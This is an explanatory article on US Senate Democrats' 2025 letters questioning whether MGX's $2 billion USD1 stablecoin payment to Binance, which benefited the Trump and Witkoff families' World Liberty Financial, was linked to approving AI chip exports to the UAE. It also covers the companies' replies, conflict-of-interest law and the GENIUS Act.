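# Senate Democrats' letters on the MGX–USD1 stablecoin payment and AI chip exports to the UAE

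## The $2 billion USD1 payment and the rules on selling AI chips to the UAE

In 2025, Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and other US Senate Democrats asked whether a payment that benefited a company of the Trump and Witkoff families was connected to the Trump administration's decision to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy large numbers of advanced AI chips. Starting in May, they sent letters to ethics officials, cabinet secretaries and the companies involved.

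MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, made the payment to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It paid in USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value (here one US dollar) because its issuer holds reserves of equal worth. USD1 is a product of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that the two families and their partners founded in 2024. Two weeks after World Liberty made the payment public, the administration agreed to give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of them would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with the same chairman as MGX. The White House and World Liberty deny that the two deals were connected. Lipton, Yaffe-Bellany, Hope and colleagues (2025) investigated the deals for the New York Times and found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one in return for the other.

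### How the payment worked

Binance (2025) announced the sale of a minority stake to MGX on 12 March 2025 and called it the largest investment ever paid in crypto. The company said the payment was in a stablecoin but did not say which one. World Liberty did not announce USD1 until 25 March. On 1 May, Zach Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty, told a conference in Dubai that MGX would use USD1, according to Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025).

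The tokens existed by then. The accounting firm Crowe examined the reserves, and its *Independent Accountants’ Examination Report* (2025) puts the supply of USD1 at $127,970,980 on 22 April and $2,127,970,380 on 30 April, an increase $600 short of $2 billion. Nearly all the new tokens were on the blockchain associated with Binance. Crowe does not identify the buyer, but the amount, date and blockchain all fit MGX's purchase. MGX therefore cannot have settled the deal in USD1 before the last week of April, about six weeks after announcing it.

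BitGo, not World Liberty, issues USD1. World Liberty owns the brand together with an affiliate, SC Financial Technologies. BitGo is a US company that stores digital assets for institutions. It creates one token for each dollar a buyer delivers, puts the dollars in reserve, looks after the reserve and redeems the tokens. On 30 April the whole reserve was held in a trust for the token holders and invested in a single government money market fund, which holds cash and short-term debt. MGX gave its tokens to Binance in return for the stake. Binance then had a claim on $2 billion of the reserve, and could keep the tokens, transfer them or redeem them with BitGo for a dollar each.

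Holders of USD1 receive no interest from the issuer. BitGo pays most of the interest earned on the reserve to World Liberty, the company behind the coin. In its January 2026 share prospectus, BitGo calls these payments "stablecoin sponsor fees" and defines them as consisting mainly of reserve interest owed to the client. World Liberty's income therefore depends on how long the tokens stay outstanding. It would continue if Binance sold or spent the tokens, because the reserve would remain whole, but would stop if Binance or a later holder redeemed them, because BitGo would pay out the dollars and destroy the tokens.

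MGX bought part of Binance, so it is inaccurate to say that it "invested $2 billion in World Liberty". World Liberty gave up no shares in that transaction and cannot spend the reserve, which must remain available to redeem the tokens. BitGo records the money as a liability, "deposits from stablecoin holders", matched by an equal amount of restricted cash. Lipton and colleagues more accurately describe a $2 billion deposit, although the deposit is with BitGo. The distinction affects the scale of the alleged favour, because World Liberty could have used a $2 billion investment itself, whereas this payment brought it the interest. Emirati-backed buyers did reportedly purchase 49% of World Liberty for $500 million in a separate transaction.

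### What the payment was worth

Schwartz and Weiss (2025), in *How the Trump family is poised to profit from a $2 billion*, deal, calculated an upper bound for Fortune magazine. Reserves of this kind typically earned about 4% a year:

$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year.

The fund that held USD1's reserve returned slightly more, 4.24% in 2025, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026). At that rate, $2 billion would earn about $85 million a year.

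Schwartz and Weiss gave several reasons why the true sum might be lower. World Liberty might have kept part of the reserve in cash that earned nothing, though Crowe's report later ruled this out for the end of April. Binance might redeem the tokens quickly. It might also have negotiated a share of the interest, as it had with Circle, another stablecoin company, which agreed to pay Binance $60 million upfront and a monthly fee afterwards. Whether Binance had similar terms with World Liberty is not public.

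On a rough check, BitGo's accounts are consistent with the estimate by Lipton and colleagues that the payment could produce returns in the tens of millions of dollars annually. For 2025, BitGo (2026) reported $66.7 million in stablecoin revenue and $64.0 million in sponsor fees, on an average balance of $2.2 billion. It had paid or owed $38.9 million of those fees by the end of September. Five months' interest at 4.24% on the supply of 30 April comes to about $37.6 million, so the fees are close to what one would expect if that supply had stayed roughly intact over the summer. BitGo does not name the client, but the size of the balance makes it fairly safe to infer that it was World Liberty. The accounts also do not separate the tokens that MGX bought from the rest of USD1.

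In a letter to World Liberty on 14 May 2025, Warren and Merkley (2025) gave a much larger figure, writing that the deal cut the two families in "to the tune of hundreds of millions of dollars". At $80 million a year, the tokens would have to stay outstanding for two and a half years to bring in $200 million, before subtracting World Liberty's costs and its other owners' shares. The payment also made a coin only weeks old one of the largest stablecoins and presumably raised the value of the company behind it, so the families may have gained in that way too. Such a gain is harder to measure, and the senators did not show how they arrived at their figure.

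How much of the interest reached the Trump family depends on who owned World Liberty. According to the company's website, as Warren and Merkley quoted it in May, DT Marks DEFI LLC, an entity affiliated with Donald Trump and some of his relatives, owned about 60% of a holding company, WLF Holdco. The website also said that the holding company had the rights to all of the platform's net revenue except the proceeds from selling WLFI, a different token that carries votes on company decisions, as The Daily Hodl (2025) reported. The family's entity had a claim on 75% of the net revenue from WLFI sales, and some accounts confuse that percentage with its share of the stablecoin income. If all $80 million reached the holding company and there were no costs, the entity's 60% share would be $48 million. By 20 June the entity had reduced its stake, so its share of later income would have been smaller.

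Two uncertainties remain in this calculation. The first is how World Liberty divides the income with SC Financial Technologies, which co-owns the USD1 brand. Crowe's report does not give the terms. Steve Witkoff, Zach's father and the president's envoy to the Middle East, still held part of SC Financial in August 2025, according to Weiss (2025) in *Senate Democrats demand top Trump advisor Steve Witkoff provide details on crypto, investments*. The second is BitGo's share, on which sources conflict. House Oversight Committee Democrats, citing Reuters, put the Trump family's income from the whole USD1 reserve at nearly $35 million a year, assuming BitGo keeps 62% of the interest. BitGo's own accounts show that it keeps about 4% of its stablecoin revenue after sponsor fees. The remaining 38% may be the family's share of World Liberty, in which case the $35 million could be about right even though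 the explanation is wrong.

### The people on both sides

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. Lipton and colleagues put the sovereign wealth under his control at $1.5 trillion. The official seeking American chips was also the chairman of the company that chose USD1. MGX has said that it chose the coin for business and compliance reasons.

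Steve Witkoff, a New York property developer, has known Trump for about four decades. He helped found World Liberty in September 2024, two months before the election, and then became Trump's special envoy, with responsibilities that included the Gulf. World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was selling his interest. His son Zach stayed on as one of the company's leaders and its main public representative.

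David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House adviser on AI and crypto, became a central figure in the chip negotiations. He also had a distant connection to the payment through Craft Ventures, an investment firm he had helped start, which was a backer of BitGo. The White House judged Craft's stake in BitGo too small to affect his work and gave him an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it.

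Binance had settled criminal charges with the Justice Department in 2023, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had served a prison sentence for money-laundering violations, was seeking a pardon. Trump granted it in October 2025. In a letter of 5 May 2025 to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the agency that oversees officials' conflicts of interest, Warren and Merkley raised the possibility of favours "to the UAE or to Binance". The text is in *Merkley, Warren*, a press release from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley. If someone did choose USD1 to please the president, the purpose could have been a pardon, chip exports, both, or general goodwill, which makes it harder to infer a link to chips.

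### Chip licences and the May 2025 framework

Data centres use AI chips, designed mainly by the American company Nvidia, to train and run large AI models. The US government treats the most capable chips as sensitive technology because they can also support weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. To sell them to a buyer in the UAE, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.

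American officials' main worry about the UAE was its ties to China. G42 had formed wide-ranging partnerships with Chinese technology companies, and the Emirati armed forces had held joint exercises with China's. Officials feared that chips might reach China, or that Chinese users might gain access to Emirati data centres and train military systems there. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official under Joe Biden, told Lipton and colleagues that he had warned Sheikh Tahnoon to choose between the United States and China. The Biden administration eventually allowed G42 a small number of chips through a supervised deal with Microsoft, and G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology. G42 says it is committed to safeguards and auditing that keep American technology out of the wrong hands.

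The Biden administration also wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many high-end chips could go to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration withdrew it in mid-May 2025, while the president was touring the Gulf. In a letter of 19 May to the secretaries of commerce and state, eight Senate Democrats (2025) called the withdrawal and the new Gulf deals together "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions". The withdrawal removed the planned cap on quantities, but exports to the UAE still needed a licence from the Commerce Department.

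Trump announced a framework agreement in Abu Dhabi that month. Under a proposal that had reached US negotiators in early May, the UAE would receive up to 500,000 chips a year, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier version. A fifth would go to G42, about as many as the earlier version had allowed the whole country. The Emiratis would spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States over a decade. Some US officials wanted an advance guarantee that the UAE would end its military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks argued that further demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle security terms later. In September 2025 the agreement still needed final approval.

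There was a policy case for the framework unrelated to stablecoins. Sacks argued that the United States would lead in AI if American chips ran the world's data centres, and that Gulf states would invest in Chinese technology if they were refused American technology. The eight senators disagreed on security grounds. They also objected that chips were scarce and that filling Gulf orders would make American start-ups wait longer for theirs. An official could sincerely hold either view, so support for the exports is weak evidence of a corrupt motive.

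### What the senators could compel

Warren was the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, its senior member from the minority party. The committee's work covers export controls as well as finance, but a ranking member cannot call its hearings or issue its subpoenas alone, so a letter from minority senators is only a request. Warren and Merkley gave OGE four days to reply and asked World Liberty to preserve its records, but they could not penalize either for refusing. Companies based in Abu Dhabi or the Cayman Islands had even less reason to fear a penalty.

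Senate Democrats had more leverage through their votes on the GENIUS Act, a bill to regulate stablecoins that was then before the Senate. According to Schwartz and Weiss, concern over the USD1 deal led several Democrats who had backed an earlier version to oppose the latest draft.

OGE writes ethics rules for the executive branch, reviews financial disclosures and advises agencies. It can press an agency to investigate one of its officials, but it cannot subpoena witnesses or prosecute anyone. It has even less power over the president, because the main criminal conflict-of-interest law, Section 208, does not cover him. Its acting director in May 2025, Jamieson Greer, was also Trump's trade representative.

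Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, have stronger investigative powers. They can demand their department's files, subpoena documents from outsiders and refer evidence of a crime to the Justice Department. As Weiss noted, two senators asked inspectors general to investigate in the autumn of 2025, but each inspector general decides whether to open a case and can investigate only matters involving their own department. The White House, where Sacks worked, has no inspector general.

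## The letters of May and June 2025 and the companies' answers

Senate Democrats sent five letters about the USD1 payment or the chip exports in the six weeks after Zach Witkoff's announcement in Dubai. The first, from Merkley and Warren, covered both subjects. In the later letters, the senators mostly asked companies about the stablecoin and cabinet secretaries about the chips. World Liberty's lawyers answered twice. There is no known public reply from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the Commerce and State departments, MGX or Binance, though any of them may have answered privately.

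| Date (2025) | From | To | Main request | Deadline | Chips raised? | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Merkley, Warren | Jamieson Greer, OGE | Explain the ethics rules and safeguards | 9 May | Yes | None known |
| 6 May | Richard Blumenthal | Zach Witkoff, World Liberty | Disclose owners, revenue and foreign dealings | 19 May | No | Lawyers' letter, 15 May |
| 14 May | Warren, Merkley | Zach Witkoff, World Liberty | Hand over communications with officials about stablecoins | 29 May | No | Lawyers' letter, 29 May |
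| 19 May | Warren and seven others | Howard Lutnick, Commerce; Marco Rubio, State | Reconsider the Gulf chip deals | None | Yes | None known |
| 10 June | Warren, Merkley | Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, MGX; Richard Teng, Binance | Explain the choice of USD1 | 24 June | No | None known |

### The letter to the ethics office

Merkley and Warren raised their suspicion in a letter to Greer about ten days before Trump announced the chip framework in Abu Dhabi. In the text released by Merkley's office, they warned that the president would decide "in the coming weeks" whether to relax export controls for the UAE, and that Sheikh Tahnoon had recently met him to argue for relaxing them. But the decision was already pending, and the sheikh had been seeking chips since the Biden administration, so the sequence of events does not show that the payment helped bring about the framework.

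Their five questions were mostly about rules, and none was about chips. They asked whether OGE advised officials, including presidents, on profiting from digital assets, and whether Trump or his family had sought such advice. They also asked how the government would detect a quid pro quo (an official favour in return for a payment), what stopped foreign actors or people seeking pardons from buying influence through the president's businesses, and which ethics rules, if any, prohibited a president from issuing a stablecoin. Last, they asked whether the State Department's ethics officer had vetted Steve Witkoff's involvement in the deal between MGX and Binance.

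The senators suggested that the payment might violate the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting "any present, Emolument, Office, or Title" from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. An emolument is a payment or profit. A violation does not require the official to do anything in return, so if the clause applied, the senators would not have had to connect the payment to the chips.

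It is uncertain whether the Foreign Emoluments Clause applied. MGX is a state-backed company, not the Emirati government, and it gave its tokens to Binance. The Trump family gained from interest on the reserve, and that interest first passed through BitGo and World Liberty. During Trump's first term, Justice Department lawyers argued that an emolument meant pay for an official's services, while Trump's opponents argued that it included ordinary business profits. Blumenthal led members of Congress in one of the lawsuits. An appeals court dismissed it in 2020 because individual members had no standing to sue, and did not settle the definition.

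Merkley and Warren also cited bribery law. Under the federal statute, an official commits a crime by corruptly seeking or accepting something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The benefit can go to someone else, so a payment to a family company could qualify, and an agreement is enough even if the official never delivers. But prosecutors must prove that the benefit to the president's family was given in exchange for the decision that pleased the UAE, not just that both occurred. Lipton and colleagues reported that Trump has also pointed out that he has broad immunity for his official actions. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper in April that there were no conflicts because his children managed his assets in a trust, although he still benefits from it.

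The senators' figure for the gain is less persuasive than their account of the conflict of interest. They wrote that MGX would "likely indirectly pay the Trump and Witkoff families hundreds of millions of dollars", and listed returns on the $2 billion as a further benefit. But interest is the only income the payment is known to have produced, and at about $80 million a year, it would take years to add up to hundreds of millions.

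Warren and Merkley repeated the figure on 14 May. Their footnote for it cites the Justice Department's announcement of Binance's guilty plea, which is unrelated to World Liberty's income. They also quoted a Reuters estimate that the Trump family had received about $400 million in fees from World Liberty, but Reuters published that estimate in March, before MGX paid. An estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year would have been easier to defend and still large enough to create a serious conflict of interest.

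### The requests to World Liberty

On 6 May, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and the ranking member of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, opened what he called a preliminary inquiry into the president's crypto ventures. In his letter (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2025), he treated the MGX payment as one of several foreign connections. Another was Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur who had put $75 million into World Liberty's WLFI token while facing a civil fraud case from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Blumenthal argued that anyone in the world could now enrich the president and use the blockchain's pseudonymity to hide it.

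Blumenthal asked Zach Witkoff nine questions about World Liberty's owners, its revenue, its checks on foreign governments' investments and any talks about acquiring part of Binance. He also requested all communications between World Liberty and MGX, and between World Liberty and the president, his staff and Steve Witkoff. Blumenthal did not mention chips, but that request was broad enough to cover any discussion of them that World Liberty had taken part in.

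The company's lawyers replied on 15 May, four days early. "WLFI is not operating in the shadows," they wrote, according to CoinDesk's *Trump-tied World Liberty Financial Rebuffs U.S. Senator's Probe* (2025). They told Blumenthal that his request contained inaccuracies and flawed inferences, which they would not address in full. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Crypto Project Pushes Back on Senate Inquiry* (2025) quotes them as saying that World Liberty had used "rigorous diligence" to comply with its legal obligations. CoinDesk's account of the reply includes no revenue figures or list of owners and does not mention MGX.

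As their example of an inaccuracy in Blumenthal's letter, the lawyers said that World Liberty had no affiliation with Fight Fight Fight LLC, the company behind Trump's memecoin (a token that people buy largely for its association with him). Blumenthal had also written to that company, but he had only asked World Liberty to describe "any" relationship with it. His letter did contain two mistakes, neither of which affects his questions. He dated Binance's guilty plea to January 2023, though his own footnote puts it in November, and he wrote that World Liberty had not yet launched a tradeable cryptocurrency, although $2.1 billion of USD1 already existed.

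Warren and Merkley made a narrower request in a letter on 14 May (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They asked Zach Witkoff to preserve World Liberty's communications with every federal agency, but to hand over only those with current officials about stablecoins, including the MGX deal. They named nine people whose messages they wanted, including Trump, three of his sons and Steve Witkoff. The request for copies would not have covered an email about chips that did not mention the coin.

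### The case against the exports, and for them

Eight senators wrote to Lutnick and Rubio on 19 May, in the week after the Abu Dhabi announcement. Warren signed with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Elissa Slotkin, Christopher Coons, Jack Reed, Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand and Chris Van Hollen. Merkley did not sign. Reed was the senior Democrat on the armed services committee and Warner on the intelligence committee, and the letter's argument was mainly about national security.

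The senators noted that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They shared the Biden administration's fear that China's armed forces might use Gulf data centres. They wanted the agreements to protect human rights and guard against the technology being passed on to China or Russia.

The senators argued that Gulf orders would delay American ones. They pointed out that Nvidia had warned of a backlog for its newest Blackwell processors until the end of 2025, and that even OpenAI was struggling to obtain enough chips. They predicted that the deals would encourage companies to build data centres abroad, and they thought the United States was getting too little in return. The Gulf states had promised trillions of dollars of investment, but Trump had secured a few hundred billion on his trip, and the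 senators cited news reports that even that figure was inflated.

The Senate Democrats mentioned the Trump family's crypto business in one sentence. They wrote that the real benefits "appear to be to President Trump personally", because Saudi and Emirati funds had recently bought his family's cryptocurrencies. They cited the letter of 5 May, in which Merkley and Warren had described the MGX payment but no Saudi purchase. Their case against the exports did not depend on this sentence. They urged the secretaries to reconsider the deals but asked them no questions about the crypto business.

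The closest thing to a public reply is the case David Sacks was making in the same weeks. He argued inside the administration that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited with appropriate safeguards. On a podcast in May, he said the question was whether Gulf countries would be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I."

Sacks and the senators agreed that China should not get the chips, but they disagreed about whether the UAE had to accept restrictions before the United States committed itself, and about what the UAE would do if refused. Sacks's argument is strongest if Chinese companies could have supplied comparable chips in large numbers. If they could not, the administration could have held out for better terms at little risk.

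Opposition to the exports also came from within the Trump administration. David Feith, the senior director for technology on Trump's National Security Council, had favoured restricting foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Trump dismissed him in early April, several weeks before MGX paid in USD1. Both the security argument and the administration's movement towards the Emirati position therefore existed independently of any suspicion about the stablecoin.

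### Why MGX chose USD1

World Liberty's lawyers, Teresa Goody Guillén and Jonathan Barr of BakerHostetler, answered Warren and Merkley on 29 May. The senators quoted parts of the answer in their next letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The lawyers wrote that without USD1, the parties would have settled in a foreign currency, "most likely UAE dirhams". They presented the deal as an example of the coin's purpose, saying it kept a large international transaction in dollars and added to global demand for the currency.

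This argument has some merit, since the dollars behind USD1 went into a US government money market fund. But another dollar stablecoin with similar reserves would have had the same effect, and MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars. Warren and Merkley complained that the lawyers had not meaningfully addressed what the Trump family stood to gain.

The senators thought the answer made the choice of USD1 harder to understand, because MGX and Binance had not needed World Liberty's coin to complete the sale if they had been willing to use dirhams. They asked why the companies had chosen a new coin with no track record, "beyond the obvious benefit of gaining favor" with the administration. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, since a company can have a commercial reason for trying a new means of payment. World Liberty was neither the buyer nor the seller, so its lawyers' account of what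 the two companies would otherwise have done is also second-hand.

That account is hard to reconcile with Binance's announcement. Thirteen days before World Liberty made USD1 public, Binance had said that MGX was paying in a stablecoin. If the companies had a different dollar stablecoin in mind, the alternative to USD1 was not dirhams. If they already meant USD1, they knew about it before the public did. A stablecoin backed by dirhams would fit both statements, but the lawyers did not mention one in the passages the senators quoted.

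On 10 June Warren and Merkley wrote to the chief executives of MGX and Binance. They asked whether the companies had considered dollars, dirhams or other stablecoins, such as Tether's USDT, and why they had rejected them. They also asked whether the companies had chosen USD1 to curry favour with Trump, and whether anyone had calculated how much World Liberty would earn. They requested the companies' communications about USD1 with each other, World Liberty and the US government. Again they did not mention chips, although Sheikh Tahnoon chaired MGX and they had described his interest in the chip decision five weeks earlier.

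MGX gave the New York Times a partial explanation in September. Asked whether the deal was meant to support the two families or secure chips, a spokeswoman said that MGX had compared several stablecoins on their "business suitability", the jurisdiction and currency of the assets backing them, and their "compliance history", and had selected USD1 on that basis.

These criteria are legitimate, but they do not obviously favour USD1. Circle, an American company, already issued a much larger stablecoin, USDC, with dollar reserves. USD1 was weeks old and had almost no compliance history of its own, though BitGo had a longer record as a custodian. MGX did not name the coins it had rejected or say how they had scored. Its statement suggests that the alternative was another stablecoin, contrary to what World Liberty's lawyers had told the senators.

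### The GENIUS Act

The senators used the payment as an argument in the debate over the GENIUS Act. Democrats had already tried and failed to amend the bill to stop the Trump family from issuing a stablecoin. In their letter of 5 May, Merkley and Warren objected that the bill would not prevent foreign governments from using the president's stablecoin to send him money. Merkley proposed a separate ban, the End Crypto Corruption Act, days before a scheduled Senate vote. It would have covered the president, the vice president, senior officials, members of Congress and their immediate families, according to CryptoSlate's *Senate bill seeks to block presidential crypto gains amid TRUMP memecoin controversy*.

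The Senate effort stalled that week. Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Stablecoin Bill Collides With Trump Crypto Conflicts* (2025) reported that the draft already prohibited lawmakers and senior executive officials from issuing stablecoins while in office, and that Democrats demanded that it make clear the ban applied to the president and vice president. Warren and Merkley warned in their 14 May letter to Zach Witkoff that the bill would extend the reach of USD1 and leave its regulation to agencies that Trump claimed to control directly.

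The Democrats' leverage did not last. In mid-June, Republicans objected when Senator Jeff Merkley offered his amendments on the Senate floor. In *Merkley Blasts Senate Republicans Blocking Strong Anti-Corruption Measures in Cryptocurrency Legislation*, his office cited the letter to OGE and two follow-up letters as part of his case, but did not mention any answer from OGE. The Senate passed the bill on 17 June by 68 votes to 30. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least fifteen votes for it came from the Democratic side. Trump signed it into law on 18 July.

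The final law's ban covered members of Congress but not the president, an omission that TechRepublic's *GENIUS Act Sets Stablecoin Rules, Leaves Trump Exemption Intact* called a "Trump exemption." Even a ban that named him might not have covered the USD1 income, depending on its wording. BitGo issues the coin, so a rule against "issuing" a stablecoin would not clearly have required the Trump family to give up its share of World Liberty.

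Another provision of the *GENIUS Act* (2025) preserved the arrangement that made the payment valuable by barring stablecoin issuers from paying holders interest merely for holding or using the coins. An issuer can keep the interest on its reserve or share it with a business partner, as BitGo does with World Liberty, but cannot pay it to a holder such as Binance on those grounds.

A later Senate Republican proposal, a revised draft of a broader crypto bill called the Clarity Act, would bar the president and other federal officials from issuing or sponsoring a digital asset in return for payment, according to a summary from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office. "Sponsor" might describe World Liberty's role better than "issue". But according to the summary, the ban covers only officials and their spouses, not adult children such as Eric Trump, and Bitcoin Magazine's *New Clarity Act Draft Would Bar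 Trump and Officials From Issuing Crypto* reported that the ban would expire in 2029.

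## The autumn 2025 letters on Steve Witkoff's and David Sacks's conflicts of interest

In their spring letters, the senators had argued mostly from the order of public events. They had more evidence after 15 September 2025, when Lipton and colleagues published their investigation in the New York Times. The reporters had read private correspondence and interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously, about what Steve Witkoff and David Sacks did in the chip talks. The article was part of the work that won the newspaper's staff a Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting.

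The reporters found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal for the other, but their account raised a separate legal question about whether Witkoff and Sacks should have taken part in the chip talks. An official can break conflict-of-interest law without a quid pro quo, and Senate Democrats focused most of their autumn letters on that possibility.

### What the Times reported about the two officials

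Witkoff had done business with the Emiratis long before he became an envoy. In 2013 and again in 2019, they invested in the Park Lane, a New York hotel his company had bought. Marty Edelman, a lawyer who worked on the hotel deal and is close to Witkoff, later became G42's general counsel. Both men attended a dinner Trump gave for Sheikh Tahnoon in March 2025, where Witkoff sat next to the sheikh. World Liberty announced USD1 a few days later.

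Four administration officials told Lipton and colleagues that White House staff saw Witkoff as a valuable supporter of the UAE because the president listened to him. Two people said he told senior White House officials that it was vital to finish the chip deal before Trump's trip to the Gulf. The reporters also read text messages in which Talal Al Kaissi, a government affairs executive at G42, praised Witkoff and said a company official was seeking Witkoff's help. G42 wanted help with the Commerce Department, which was moving cautiously on exports. The texts are evidence that G42 tried to enlist Witkoff, but they don't show whether he agreed.

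The UAE also wanted TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to build a factory there. According to three people, Witkoff argued at a spring meeting that it was the wrong time to push for this, though he and Sacks later backed the idea. A White House official said Witkoff "was not in those meetings". The final agreement did not include the factory.

Nobody disputes that Sacks took part in the negotiations. The reporters wrote that he argued for large exports in meetings from late April, including one with Emirati diplomats, while the White House said he joined in May. Some of his colleagues were uneasy about his past AI investments and his business ties to the Gulf. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees, had been an early investor in Craft Ventures, where Sacks still worked. Craft said the Emirati money was a tiny percentage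 of its funds, and the White House said Sacks had known no UAE representatives before entering government.

The reporters also found that Fiacc Larkin, G42's head of crypto, had joined World Liberty in January 2025 as "chief strategic adviser". Larkin was therefore helping the Witkoffs' company while his employer, G42, was seeking chips from the government in which Steve Witkoff served. Larkin may have helped bring MGX and World Liberty together, but the article contains no evidence that he discussed chips with anyone at World Liberty. He did not respond to the reporters. G42 did not answer their questions about him, but said it had rigorous rules on conflicts of interest.

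### What Section 208 requires

Section 208 applies to executive branch officials other than the president and vice president. An official violates it by participating "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which he knows he has a financial interest, unless he has a waiver or an exemption applies. The penalty can be a fine or imprisonment. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone offered him anything or that his interest changed his advice.

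Warren had invoked the law in a simpler case during Trump's first term. She and other lawmakers objected that Marc Short, the vice president's chief of staff, and his wife owned shares in three of the five companies the administration thought most likely to produce a Covid-19 vaccine (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). The connection between the official matter and the asset was plain, because a decision to favour one of those companies could have raised the value of its shares.

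Each element has a technical meaning:

- **Personal and substantial participation** includes making a recommendation or giving advice, so an official need not negotiate or sign anything. His part must be significant to the matter, but a single step can be enough if it is an important one.
- **A particular matter** is one that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of a small identifiable group. A contract or a licence qualifies. A broad policy affecting large parts of the economy usually does not.
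- **A known financial interest** means that the official knows he could gain or lose from the matter. The effect must be direct and predictable, not a remote possibility. The interests of his spouse and minor children count as his own.
- **A waiver** is a written finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. He must disclose the interest first and receive the waiver before he participates.

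### How the law applies to Witkoff

The accounts conflict most sharply over whether Witkoff participated in the chip talks. A White House spokeswoman told Lipton and colleagues that he was "briefed" on them but "did not participate". Receiving a briefing is not participation in the legal sense, but urging senior officials to close the deal by a certain date is a recommendation, and it could well be substantial if it came when they were deciding whether to hold out for better terms. The evidence that he did so comes from two anonymous sources, and investigators would need testimony or messages to confirm it.

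The chip agreement was probably a particular matter, because it concerned one country and the proposal reserved a fifth of the chips for one company. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule would be much harder to bring under the law, because the rule's planned limits covered many countries.

Financial interest is the hardest element to prove. Witkoff still had interests in World Liberty and SC Financial in August 2025, and he signed the form that listed them, so he knew what he owned. But the chip agreement also had to affect the value of those interests, and World Liberty does not sell chips. MGX had already paid in USD1 when Trump announced the framework. Witkoff's advice directly affected his holdings if MGX chose the coin, or left the tokens outstanding, to help its chairman obtain chips, but not if MGX would have chosen the coin regardless of what Washington decided about chips. Under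 Section 208, prosecutors would not have to prove a bargain, but they would still need to connect the payment to the chips.

Zach Witkoff's stake does not fill this gap, because the law does not count the interests of adult children. A separate, broader ethics regulation can require an official to stay out of a matter when a close relative is a party or represents one, and a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. An official who breaks that regulation can face discipline but not prosecution. Like the law, the regulation would require a connection to the chip agreement, to which World Liberty was not a party.

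The White House has not published a waiver for Witkoff. He did not need one if he stayed out of the talks. If he took part and the other elements were met, his only defence would be an unpublished waiver.

### Sacks's waiver

Sacks was in a stronger legal position. On 31 March 2025, David Warrington, the White House counsel, signed a waiver that allowed him to work on decisions that might affect his investments. Accounts differ on when Sacks joined the chip negotiations, but both put it after the waiver. Less than two weeks before the waiver, Sheikh Tahnoon had announced that he and Sacks had met in Washington to discuss AI "investment opportunities", but the White House described that conversation as one of a series of "meet-and-greets".

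Warrington reasoned that AI investments were less than 2% of Sacks's personal holdings and AI shares less than 1% of Craft's. These percentages are less reassuring for a rich man than for most officials, since 2% of a $100 million fortune is $2 million. Warrington also noted that Sacks and Craft were selling almost all of their remaining stakes in AI companies and would finish by the end of June, six weeks after Trump announced the framework. Craft later said Sacks had completed the sales, but would not say when.

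The reasons for the waiver that Lipton and colleagues quoted concern what Sacks and Craft owned, not who had invested in Craft. The Abu Dhabi fund's investment gave Sacks's firm a reason to stay on good terms with the fund, which Sheikh Tahnoon oversaw, and a waiver based on the size of Sacks's AI holdings does little to address that concern. The investment did not necessarily give Sacks a financial interest in the chip deal, and the White House said he had none.

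In a separate letter in September, Warren and other Democrats asked Sacks how many days he had worked for the government. He was a special government employee, which let him keep his job at Craft, but the law reserves that status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year.

### The letters of September and October

Warren and Elissa Slotkin wrote on 23 September to the acting inspectors general of the Commerce and State departments and the acting director of OGE. According to The Hill, they asked for an investigation of Witkoff and Sacks, saying the two may have helped a foreign power acquire sensitive technology "in exchange for personal benefit". The senators made this claim conditional on public reporting being accurate, but the Times had not reported an exchange. Their other claim, that the conduct "may have violated federal ethics laws", was better supported.

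The senators' choice of inspectors general made sense for Witkoff, who was a State Department employee during the chip talks. CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal* noted that he had worked there for six months before he moved to the White House. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether anyone had pressed its officials to approve exports. Neither the State nor the Commerce inspector general could look into Sacks's work at the White House itself.

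Adam Schiff and seven other Democratic senators, including Slotkin, wrote to Witkoff on 22 October. World Liberty had said in May that he was "in the process of fully divesting" and had "no financial interest in WLFI deals". But he still listed his stake on a disclosure form in August, and part-owners of a company ordinarily gain from its deals. "Your failure to divest your ownership in these assets raises serious questions," the senators wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported.

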